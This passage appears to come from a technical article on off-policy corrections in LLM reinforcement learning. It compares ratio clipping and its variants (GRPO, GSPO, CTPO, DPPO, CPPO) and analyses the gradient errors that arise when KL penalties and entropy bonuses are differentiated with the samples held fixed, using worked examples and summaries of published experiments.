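Only the staleness factor is exactly 1 at the first update on a batch, so a trainer that takes one step per batch still omits prefix and suffix ratios that differ from 1.

### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

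PPO replaces each term $\rho_tA_t$ of the surrogate, where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage, with

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the token's gradient becomes zero once $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero once $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. In all other cases it is the surrogate's gradient, unchanged.

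Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) applies the same rule with a group-based advantage like the one described earlier. In a group of $G$ responses, all tokens of response $i$ share one value $A_i$:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big],\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}.$$

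Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. In the original GRPO objective, the denominator of $r_{i,t}$ is $\pi_{\text{old}}$ rather than $\mu$, so GRPO omits the mismatch factor as well as the prefix and suffix ratios. At the first update, every $r_{i,t}$ is 1, no matter how much the generation software's probabilities differ from the training software's.

Clipping either keeps a token's term or deletes it, so it can't restore a missing factor. In the earlier 100-token task, where the probability of a right token rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the surrogate gradient is about a third of the true one. With plain rewards, only fully correct responses contribute to the gradient, and the ratio of a right token can't exceed $1/0.9\approx1.11$, so clipping at 1.2 never removes any of their terms.

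Clipping also only weakly limits how far the policy moves. When it removes a token's gradient, other tokens' gradients still change the same parameters and can push that token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range.

Because clipping is one-sided, a token with a negative advantage and a very large ratio keeps its full gradient. In *Trust Region Masking*, Li and colleagues warn that numerical mismatch can produce such ratios by accident. In their earlier example, a token has probability 0.9 in generation and 0.001 in training. They give the ratio as 900, but it is about 0.001, which would give almost no gradient. A ratio of 900 requires the reverse, a probability of 0.001 in generation and 0.9 in training, and $\mu$ samples such a token only once in a thousand visits to the state.

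Two common variants bound the importance weight instead of zeroing the gradient. Truncated importance sampling replaces $\rho_t$ with $\min(\rho_t,C)$ for some cap $C$. CISPO clips the ratio, detaches it, and multiplies it by the advantage and the log-probability, so every token keeps a gradient. Neither variant limits how far the policy can move, and both still weight each token by its own ratio alone.

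### Ratios for whole responses and for prefixes

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) gives every token in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of the token-level ratios:

$$\rho^{\text{GSPO}}=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\rho_t\Big)^{1/|y|}.$$

GSPO clips this number once for the whole response. The root keeps the ratio close to 1 even for long responses, but the result is no longer the sequence-level ratio $w$. In the 100-token task, a fully correct response has $w\approx3.02$, but its GSPO ratio is about 1.011, the same as a single token's.

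In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues instead multiply the token-level ratios from the start of the response up to and including token $t$. Their method, cumulative token policy optimisation (CTPO), therefore keeps the prefix ratio and drops only the suffix ratio.

The table compares these choices on the two-token task, again with $\mu=(0.5,\,0.8)$, $\pi=(0.6,\,0.9)$ and plain rewards. It lists the weight on each token's score and the resulting derivatives, without clipping or division by length.

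| Ratio | Weight on first token | Weight on second token | Derivative for $p_1$ | Derivative for $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level (PPO) | 1.2 | 1.125 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 1.162 | 1.162 | 0.775 | 0.516 |
| Cumulative (CTPO) | 1.2 | 1.35 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Sequence-level (exact) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The cumulative ratio corrects only the second derivative, so its update points further from the true direction than the token-level update does. GSPO's derivatives are both too small by the same factor, so its direction is exactly right here, but only because a single response earns a reward. When several do, the exact formula may weight one ten times as heavily as another, and GSPO's root nearly removes that difference.

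The cumulative ratio has less variance than $w$ early in a response, but this advantage disappears towards the end. In the earlier variance model, its mean square at token $t$ is $(1+v)^t$, which reaches the mean square of $w$ at the last token. CTPO therefore also needs clipping. The logarithm of the ratio is a sum of $t$ terms, so its typical size grows like $\sqrt t$ if the terms are independent. Zhang and colleagues widen the clipping range of the logarithm at the same rate. Their settings allow ratios from about 0.98 to 1.05 at the first token, 0.78 to 1.65 at token 100 and 0.11 to 87 at token 8,000.

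The prefix ratio is enough only with the correct advantage for each token, but CTPO's training objective uses one group-relative advantage for the whole response. The objective is also written without a stop-gradient around the prefix ratio. Differentiating it exactly as written would give each token an extra term from every later position. In the two-token task at $\pi=\mu$, the derivatives would be 1.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, which is the kind of double counting described earlier. Detaching the prefix ratio avoids this.

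### Discarding responses and limiting divergence

Other methods keep the token-level ratios and try to use them only where $\pi$ and $\mu$ are close. One is the trust region masking described earlier, which discards any response whose KL divergence exceeds a threshold at some token. The trainer still divides by the full batch size, so discarding responses also makes the update smaller.

Long responses are rejected more often, because each additional token is another chance to cross the threshold. If one token in 10,000 crosses it, independently of the others, about 90% of 1,000-token responses pass but only 37% of 10,000-token responses do. Li and colleagues acknowledge this bias and propose versions that adjust for length. They recommend checking that at least 70% of responses pass, but they also show that a high pass rate doesn't make the masked surrogate close to the full one, because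 the few rejected responses can have enormous ratios.

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), by Qi and colleagues, works token by token. Like PPO, it deletes a gradient only if the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. But the test for deletion is the divergence between the two distributions, not the ratio of the sampled token. The simplest version uses the change in that token's probability,

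$$D_t=\big|\mu(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\big|.$$

In the earlier examples, DPPO can therefore block the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 and allow the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is the opposite of what ratio clipping does. The measure $D_t$ needs no extra memory, but it is only a lower bound on the total variation distance. For example, it is zero if two other tokens exchange probabilities while the sampled token's probability stays the same.

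Cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimisation (CPPO) applies two constraints that Mao and colleagues derive from their bound: position-dependent limits and a cap on each prefix's average divergence. If the early tokens diverge a lot, the cap leaves less room for later ones to diverge. Like masking and DPPO, CPPO is meant to keep the missing factors close to 1 rather than put them back, so it doesn't multiply anything by the prefix ratio.

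### Experiments on a mixture-of-experts model

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, published the largest of these studies in December 2025. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. To make the numerical mismatch severe, the team generated text at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit precision. They tested the models on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each.

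Their baseline, MiniRL, has the objective

$$J_{\text{MiniRL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_tM_t\ \mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $A$ is the reward minus the group average and $M_t$ is 0 for clipped tokens and 1 for the rest. The weight compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\mu$, so it corrects for both mismatch and staleness at the current token. The clipping rule compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it responds only to staleness. The team also capped the weight at 5.

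In the on-policy runs, the trainer took one step on each batch of 1,024 responses, so clipping has no effect and the weight corrects only for mismatch. The team compared the baseline with two altered versions.

| On-policy version | Result |
|---|---|
| MiniRL | Stable, with the best scores |
| Dividing by response length | Stable, with lower scores |
| Leaving out the mismatch factor | Rapid collapse |

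Dividing by length gives lower scores because it changes the objective. With a fixed baseline $b$ and $\pi=\mu$, the update is the exact gradient of the average of $(R-b)/|y|$. This objective penalizes a wrong answer less the longer it is.

For the off-policy runs, the team generated 2, 4 or 8 times as many responses per batch and took one gradient step for every 1,024 responses. Training now needed both clipping and *routing replay*. Rounding differences and small parameter changes can both change which subnetworks, called experts, process a token, and this can make the token's probability jump. Routing replay prevents these jumps by recording which experts the model used and forcing it to use them again during the update.

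The study compared two forms of replay. R2 replays the experts that the training software chose under the old parameters, which reduces staleness. R3 replays the experts that the generation software chose, which reduces both staleness and mismatch. Both make the token-level ratios more like those of an ordinary model and keep the missing prefix and suffix ratios closer to 1.

Forcing the experts introduces a bias, because training improves a policy with forced experts, whereas the finished model chooses its own. R2 avoids this bias on the first mini-batch, where the current parameters would choose the same experts anyway, but R3 can force different experts even then. In the on-policy runs, R3 reduced the mismatch but didn't improve the scores. R2 did better than R3 with 2 steps per batch. With 4 or 8 steps, R3 did better and training with R2 became unstable. Zheng and colleagues suggest that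 R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the policy changes little, and that the benefit outweighs the bias when it changes a lot.

These results partly conflict with those of Ma and colleagues, who introduced R3 and reported gains from it in on-policy training. The Qwen team points out that the earlier runs lasted at most 180 steps and generated text at 16-bit precision, where mismatch is smaller.

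Training collapsed without the mismatch factor, which is good evidence that the token-level ratio matters. The team didn't train a model with the sequence-level ratio, so the study can't show how much leaving out the ratios that every version omitted affected training. The stable runs, both on-policy and off-policy, reached similar peak scores, which suggests that stability mattered more in this setting than the remaining error in the gradient.

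### What happened when developers tested their own methods

Each of the other comparisons comes from people who designed one of the methods being compared. Zhang and colleagues tested CTPO on models that solve competition mathematics problems using Python code. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 40,000 problems, with the same batch size and learning rate for each method. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 32 attempts per problem and four competitions.

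| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |

The smaller model improved on all four competitions. For the larger one, CTPO was best on only two. GRPO scored 51.5 on HMMT 2025 against CTPO's 48.0, and GSPO was slightly ahead on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained the larger model with the cumulative ratio and a fixed clipping range, it averaged 55.7, almost the same as with GSPO. So nearly all of CTPO's lead over GSPO at this size came from the position-dependent clipping, not from restoring the prefix ratio. Most of the improvement over fixed clipping also came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems and where the score rose from 55.5 to 65.0.

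Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. DPPO came close, but MiniRL and token-level importance sampling with no limit on how far the policy could move both collapsed.

They trace MiniRL's collapse to its clipping rule. The ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ resets to 1 with every batch, so the mismatch between $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu$ can grow throughout training without triggering the rule. To test this, they changed DPPO to measure divergence from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of $\mu$, and it collapsed too. Measuring from $\mu$ also avoids computing $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which they estimate takes about 25% of the training computation.

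A further experiment was designed to find the smallest intervention that would prevent collapse. Deleting the gradients of tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, only in below-average responses, was enough. This removed at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. At least for this model, then, a tiny fraction of updates can ruin a run, and removing them may stabilize a method while leaving the average gradient nearly as wrong as before.

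The two groups disagree about what keeps training stable. Qi and colleagues conclude that limiting how far the policy moves is essential even at very small learning rates, yet the Qwen team's on-policy runs were stable even though clipping could have no effect in them. Qi and colleagues also found that capping the importance weights made training collapse sooner, while the Qwen team capped theirs in every run. The two groups used different models, precision and training problems, so their experiments don't show why the results differ.

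Ratio clipping also slowed learning. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qi and colleagues removed both clipping limits for tokens with probability below 0.1 under $\mu$, and the reward rose faster while training stayed stable. Removing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but the model's outputs later lost their variety and the reward fell. In five larger set-ups, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and avoided the collapses that affected the older methods. On a mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without routing replay did better than GRPO and CISPO with routing replay. DPPO also reached higher reward than GRPO in two tests with a learned reward model.

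Li and colleagues tested masking on an 8-billion-parameter model. Token-level clipping widened the gap between the generation and training probabilities and lowered the score compared with unclipped ratios. Masking every response whose largest KL divergence exceeded 0.05, or every response whose average exceeded 0.001, kept the gap small. When they doubled these limits, neither rule worked alone, but the two together did. Mao and colleagues report that CPPO had a higher average score on three years of AIME problems than the methods they compared it with, including DPPO, at every model size they tried.

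These studies use different baselines, and each favours its developers' own method, so they don't reliably rank the methods. They agree more closely that large differences between $\pi$ and $\mu$ at a few tokens cause much of the instability, and that methods that target these tokens train more steadily than PPO's clipping does.

### When a constant added to the reward changes the gradient

Clipping and truncation can also make the average gradient depend on a constant added to every reward. It shouldn't, because adding the same constant doesn't change which responses are better. With unmodified ratios, the average gradient stays the same because the weighted score (the ratio times the score) averages to zero under $\mu$, just as the score does under $\pi$.

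Han and Hu show that this property generally fails once a trainer replaces the ratio $\rho$ with a clipped or truncated value $f(\rho)$. The earlier choice between two responses illustrates the problem. The rollout policy chooses A half the time and the current policy chooses it 80% of the time, so the ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the scores are 0.2 and −0.8. If we cap the ratios at 1.2, which is stricter than the caps of 2 or 5 used in practice, the average weighted score is

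$$0.5\times1.2\times0.2-0.5\times0.4\times0.8=-0.04.$$

With rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimated gradient is 0.12 instead of the true 0.16. Adding $c$ to both rewards changes the estimate to $0.12-0.04c$. The estimate is zero at $c=3$ and −0.28 at $c=10$, where training makes the better response less likely.

To correct this, Han and Hu estimate the covariance between the reward and the weighted score instead of the average of their product. In the example, the covariance is 0.14 for every $c$. It is still below 0.16 because the cap discards part of the weight. When each response has a single ratio, subtracting the group's average reward estimates this covariance up to the constant factor $(G-1)/G$.

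With token-level ratios, the group average isn't enough. Let $\bar s(s_t)$ be the average weighted score at state $s_t$ under $\mu$. Han and Hu prove that the group-mean estimator, apart from the same constant factor, has the extra term

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu\Big(R,\ \sum_t\bar s(s_t)\Big).$$

The group average is one number for the whole response, but the expected reward changes as the response unfolds. In the two-token task under $\mu$, the average reward is 0.4, while the expected reward is 0.8 after a right first token and 0 after a wrong one. The average advantage is therefore $+0.4$ after a right first token and $-0.4$ after a wrong one, and each multiplies that state's $\bar s$. The two contributions cancel if $\bar s$ is the same in both states, but it generally differs between them.

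*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets this term for a trainer that uses no importance ratio. The average score under $\mu$ is then the negative gradient of the KL divergence from $\mu$ to $\pi$. The term pulls $\pi$ towards $\mu$ where the average advantage is positive and pushes the two policies apart where it is negative, as it usually is after a mistake. This could help explain why training collapsed so quickly when Zheng and colleagues left out the mismatch factor, though they didn't measure the term.

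*Score centering* removes it by subtracting $\bar s(s_t)$ from each token's weighted score. This requires a sum over the vocabulary at every position, which is feasible, unlike the same average over all possible responses. Marek and Ryabinin introduced the method in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and tested it on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 30 billion parameters. They report that it matched or beat methods based on importance ratios, and that combining the two could help further. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from $\mu$.

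Han and Hu recommend score centering whenever a trainer clips or truncates token-level ratios. Their analysis is purely theoretical. Centering can't supply the missing prefix and suffix ratios, because the token-level quantity Han and Hu estimate without clipping is the surrogate gradient, which omits those ratios.

### When is the exact gradient the worse choice?

An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias. More responses reduce the variance but not the bias, so the exact gradient's estimate always has a lower expected squared error than the surrogate's with enough responses, though the number needed can be impractically large.

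Suppose a response consists of 1,000 independent choices, each right with probability $p$, and the reward is the fraction that are right. Expected reward is $p$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. Let $\mu$ have $p=0.5$ and $\pi$ have $p=0.55$. No choice affects the value of any other, so the missing ratios average out and the surrogate gradient is also 1. With the average reward under $\mu$ as the baseline, the surrogate estimate from one response has a variance of about 2. With the average reward under $\pi$ as the baseline, the estimate from the exact formula has a variance of about 3.2 million, so it would need about 1.6 million responses to be as accurate as the surrogate is with one.

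The result is the opposite for the 100-token task that requires every token to be right. Raising each token's probability of being right from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the mean square of the sequence-level ratio to only about 1.12, so by the earlier rule of thumb the exact formula wastes about a tenth of the samples. The surrogate gradient is a third of its proper size. With plain rewards, the exact formula adds no relative noise, because both estimates are zero unless the response is fully correct, in which case they differ by a constant factor.

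The variance of the exact gradient depends on how much the log-probabilities have moved over the whole response. The bias of the surrogate depends on that movement too, but also on how strongly the value of one token depends on the others. The variance and the bias can both be large for a long mathematical proof, because the exact weight is a product of thousands of ratios and one early mistake can make everything after it worthless.

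Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained with the full sequence-level ratio. The main argument against it is the variance calculation, which is decisive when the policies differ noticeably at thousands of tokens but not when they are very close. A trainer can estimate the mean square of $w$ from the recorded log-probabilities, but the estimate is least reliable when the variance is large, which is when it is most needed, because a few rare responses then account for most of the total.

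Reducing the gap itself helps either gradient. Han and Hu recommend using the same numerical precision and matching routines for generation and training. Taking fewer steps per batch can also reduce the gap. The gains can be large because the variance grows exponentially with the square of the change per token. In the example with 1,000 choices, moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.525 instead of 0.55 reduces the mean square of $w$ from about 21,000 to 12.

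## What happens when a KL penalty is differentiated as if the samples were fixed?

When the current policy has just generated the samples, every importance ratio is 1 and the surrogate gradient of a plain reward is exact. A KL penalty can still have the wrong gradient, because the penalty contains the policy's own probabilities. The usual penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

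Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence depends on the parameters $\theta$ through both the samples and the logarithm, so the product rule gives a sampling term and a direct term. A program that averages an estimate of the divergence over a batch and then differentiates the average returns only the direct term.

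### Three estimates of one divergence

Consider a single choice $z$, and write $\ell=\log(\pi_\theta(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(z))$ and $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_\theta(z)$. A blog post by John Schulman popularised three ways to estimate the divergence from a sample of $\pi_\theta$:

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=\ell+u-1.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the KL divergence by definition, but single values of $k_1$ can be negative and vary a lot. The extra part of $k_3$, $u-1$, averages to zero because $\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_\theta(z)=1$, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. It is never negative and usually varies less than $k_1$. $k_2$ is biased, but its average is close to the KL divergence when the two distributions are close.

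Suppose there are two outcomes, with $\pi_\theta=(0.8,\,0.2)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.5,\,0.5)$. For the two outcomes, $k_1$ is 0.470 and −0.916, while $k_3$ is 0.095 and 0.584. Both average 0.193, which is the KL divergence, but the variance of $k_3$ is one eighth that of $k_1$. The average of $k_2$ is 0.172. $k_3$ is a good choice for reporting the divergence on a chart.

### The derivatives of the estimates

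Differentiating each estimate with the sample held fixed gives the score multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\nabla_\theta k_1=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla_\theta k_2=\ell\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla_\theta k_3=(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The score averages to zero under $\pi_\theta$, so differentiating $k_1$ gives zero on average. It also follows that the direct term of the true KL gradient is zero and the sampling term, $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$, is the whole gradient. This is exactly the average derivative of $k_2$. For $k_3$, the average is

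$$-\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_\theta(z)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)=-\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta),$$

which is the gradient of the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive these three results and point to open-source training libraries that differentiate such estimates. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains the same derivation.

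In the two-outcome example, let $p$ be the probability of the first outcome. The true derivative of the divergence with respect to $p$ is $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.386$.

| Estimate | Average | Direct term | Sampling term | Sum of both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.193 | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| $k_2$ | 0.172 | **1.386** | −0.309 | 1.077 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 1.875 | −0.489 | 1.386 |

Automatic differentiation returns only the direct term. For the unbiased estimates, $k_1$ and $k_3$, the correct gradient is the sum of the direct term and the sampling term, so the direct term alone is wrong. For example, the part that $k_3$ adds to $k_1$ has an average of zero for every $\theta$, so its total derivative must be zero. Its direct term is 1.875 and its sampling term is −1.875, so dropping the sampling term gives a gradient of 1.875 instead of zero.

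Two errors cancel when $k_2$ is differentiated as if the samples were fixed. The average of $k_2$ is not the KL divergence, and its full derivative is 1.077, but omitting the sampling term leaves the correct KL gradient. Restoring that term would therefore make the gradient worse.

Tang and Munos describe the regularising effect of $k_3$ as incidental. Multiplying the extra term $u-1$ by any number $\lambda$ gives $\ell+\lambda(u-1)$, which is still an unbiased estimate of the divergence. Its average derivative is $\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which equals $1.875\lambda$ in the example. Unbiased estimates of the same quantity can therefore have average derivatives of any size and either sign.

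The $k_3$ coefficient can also be much larger in magnitude than the $k_2$ coefficient. If a sampled outcome has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, the coefficient is −499 for $k_3$ and about −6.2 for $k_2$. The ratio of the two probabilities is 500 in this example, and it can be far larger for whole responses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes and severe instability with $k_3$, but steady gradients with $k_2$, in a test on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right.

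### Is the swapped divergence a mistake or a choice?

Both $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ are zero only when the two distributions are equal. Most papers call the first one reverse KL and the second forward KL, though Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the second. Without a reward, minimising either one leads to the reference model. With a reward, they lead to different policies:

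$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*_{\text{swapped}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-R(y)},$$

where the number $\lambda^*$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The table lists how much probability the worse response keeps at the optimum.

| $\beta$ | Intended penalty | Swapped penalty |
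|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4502 | 0.4505 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.0475 |

A strong penalty keeps the policy near the reference, where the two divergences are almost equal. With a weak penalty, a policy trained with the intended divergence almost never produces the worse response. The swapped divergence grows without bound as that response's probability goes to zero, so a policy trained with it still produces the response about 5% of the time.

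Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a choice among 100 outcomes, with random starting distributions, four samples per update and 100 repetitions. When they minimised only the divergence, the correct gradient reduced it steadily. Differentiating $k_3$ reduced it more slowly, and differentiating $k_1$ let it grow, because the updates were pure noise. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy close to $\pi^*$, and closer with more samples per update. The policy trained with $k_3$ approached $\pi^*_{\text{swapped}}$, and more samples didn't bring it to $\pi^*$.

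In their paper on KL-regularised algorithms, Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the divergence as a design option, and they derive and test a separate loss for each direction. Tang and Munos contrast this with their own view that the swapped gradient in existing code is a bug. The two positions are largely compatible, because the derivative of $k_3$ is the wrong gradient for GRPO's stated penalty, which is an estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but a developer who wants the swapped divergence can still choose it deliberately.

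The swapped divergence is even easier to differentiate, given samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is an average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so treating the samples as fixed omits nothing from the gradient. Zhang and colleagues have such samples because their reference model is a recent copy of the policy, replaced periodically, and this copy also generates the samples. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with both directions. With their REINFORCE-style loss, the best scores on AIME 2024 were 59.6% for the swapped divergence and 57.8% for the intended one, while on AIME 2025 they were 50.3% and 52.1%. Each competition has 30 problems, so each gap is about half a problem, and the results don't show that either direction is better.

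Zhang and colleagues do criticise GRPO's penalty, but for a different omission. GRPO averages $k_3$ over tokens from an older policy without an importance ratio, and they propose multiplying each $k_3$ by the token-level ratio $\rho$. If the program also differentiates $\rho$, this correction repairs the swapped gradient as well:

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,(k_3+1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\rho\,\ell\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

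On fresh samples $\rho$ equals 1, but its derivative is still the score, and the score times $k_3$ gives the sampling term. In the two-outcome example, this term is −0.489, which changes the gradient from 1.875 to 1.386. If $\rho$ were detached, the gradient would stay at 1.875.

### The cost of later tokens

For a whole response, the KL divergence is the sum of the token-level divergences at the states the policy visits. Let $K(s)$ be the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at state $s$. Then

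$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_s d^\pi(s)K(s),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta K(s)+\sum_s K(s)\,\nabla_\theta d^\pi(s).$$

Differentiating $k_2$ at every token and adding up the results gives the first sum. So does computing each $K(s)$ exactly from the full vocabulary and differentiating it. Both methods omit the second sum, which is the effect of a token on the divergences at later states.

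The full gradient has a simple estimator. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of token $t$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{j\ge t}\ell_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term with $j=t$ is the token-level gradient, and the terms with $j>t$ come from the log-ratios of later tokens. The log-ratios of earlier tokens are already fixed when the policy chooses token $t$, so they can be left out, like a baseline. Tang and Munos call this the cumulative estimate. They also give a version that multiplies every token's score by the total log-ratio of the response, which has the same average but more variance.

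For example, suppose the first token is A or B, and both the policy and the reference choose A half the time. After B, the policy continues exactly as the reference would. After A, the policy always writes one particular word, to which the reference gives probability 0.135, so the divergence there is 2. The total divergence is then $0.5\times2=1$. The two models' probabilities match at the first token, so the token-level gradient for the probability of A is zero. The true derivative is 2, because raising the probability of A makes the divergent continuation more common. If the continuation after A can't change, the total divergence reaches its minimum of 0.57 when the policy chooses A 12% of the time, but a token-level penalty would leave the probability of A at one half.

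If the continuation could change and there were no reward, the token-level penalty would eventually make the policy match the reference after A too, and the total divergence would reach zero. As with the semi-gradients discussed earlier, ignoring later states does no lasting harm if the policy can reach the best choice at every state separately. That justification no longer applies when a reward opposes the penalty or the model has too little capacity.

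The token-level update also fails the symmetry test from earlier. Let $q$ be the probability of some token after A. The update for $q$ depends on the probability of reaching A, but the update for the first token doesn't depend on $q$. So even with fresh samples and exact values of $K(s)$, the penalty's update is generally not the gradient of any function.

Differentiating $k_3$ at every token has both problems. The average gradient is the sum over states of $d^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\|\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))$, which weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The swapped divergence between whole responses would weight states by how often the reference model visits them. The usual code samples states from the policy, so it isn't fully justified even if the swapped divergence was chosen on purpose. Sampling responses from the reference model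 would remove this mismatch, and minimising the swapped divergence would then be ordinary supervised training on those responses.

### Entropy bonuses

Some trainers add a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, to stop the policy from settling on a few responses too early. The usual code computes the entropy $H(s)=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ at each sampled state and differentiates the average. This gives $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\nabla_\theta H(s)$ and omits $\sum_s H(s)\nabla_\theta d^\pi(s)$. The full gradient is

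$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H(s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\nabla_\theta H(s_t)+\Big(\sum_{j>t}H(s_j)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Suppose a first token A allows only one continuation, while B allows eight. There are nine possible responses, and the entropy of the whole response is highest when each has probability 1/9, so the policy should choose A one time in nine. A per-token bonus instead makes A and B equally likely, because it doesn't account for the choices that follow B. The single response that starts with A then has probability 1/2, and each of the others has probability 1/16.

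The omission may sometimes be useful, depending on how the developer wants the penalty to treat length. Entropy is never negative, so a bonus for the entropy of the whole response rewards tokens that keep the response going. The full KL penalty favors tokens that end the response sooner, since each later token can only add to the expected penalty.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

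A trainer can subtract the detached log-ratios from the reward, giving $R-\beta\,\mathrm{sg}(\sum_t\ell_t)$, and apply the ordinary policy gradient. This produces the sampling term, which is the full gradient in expectation because the direct term of $k_1$ averages to zero. It includes each token's effect on later penalties. Early RLHF systems based on PPO worked this way. GRPO popularised the alternative of adding $k_3$ at each token to the loss and differentiating it.

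Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with fresh samples and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Full KL gradient | Stable, higher scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
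| $k_3$ in the reward | Full KL gradient minus the swapped token-level gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Swapped token-level gradient | Stable, lower scores |

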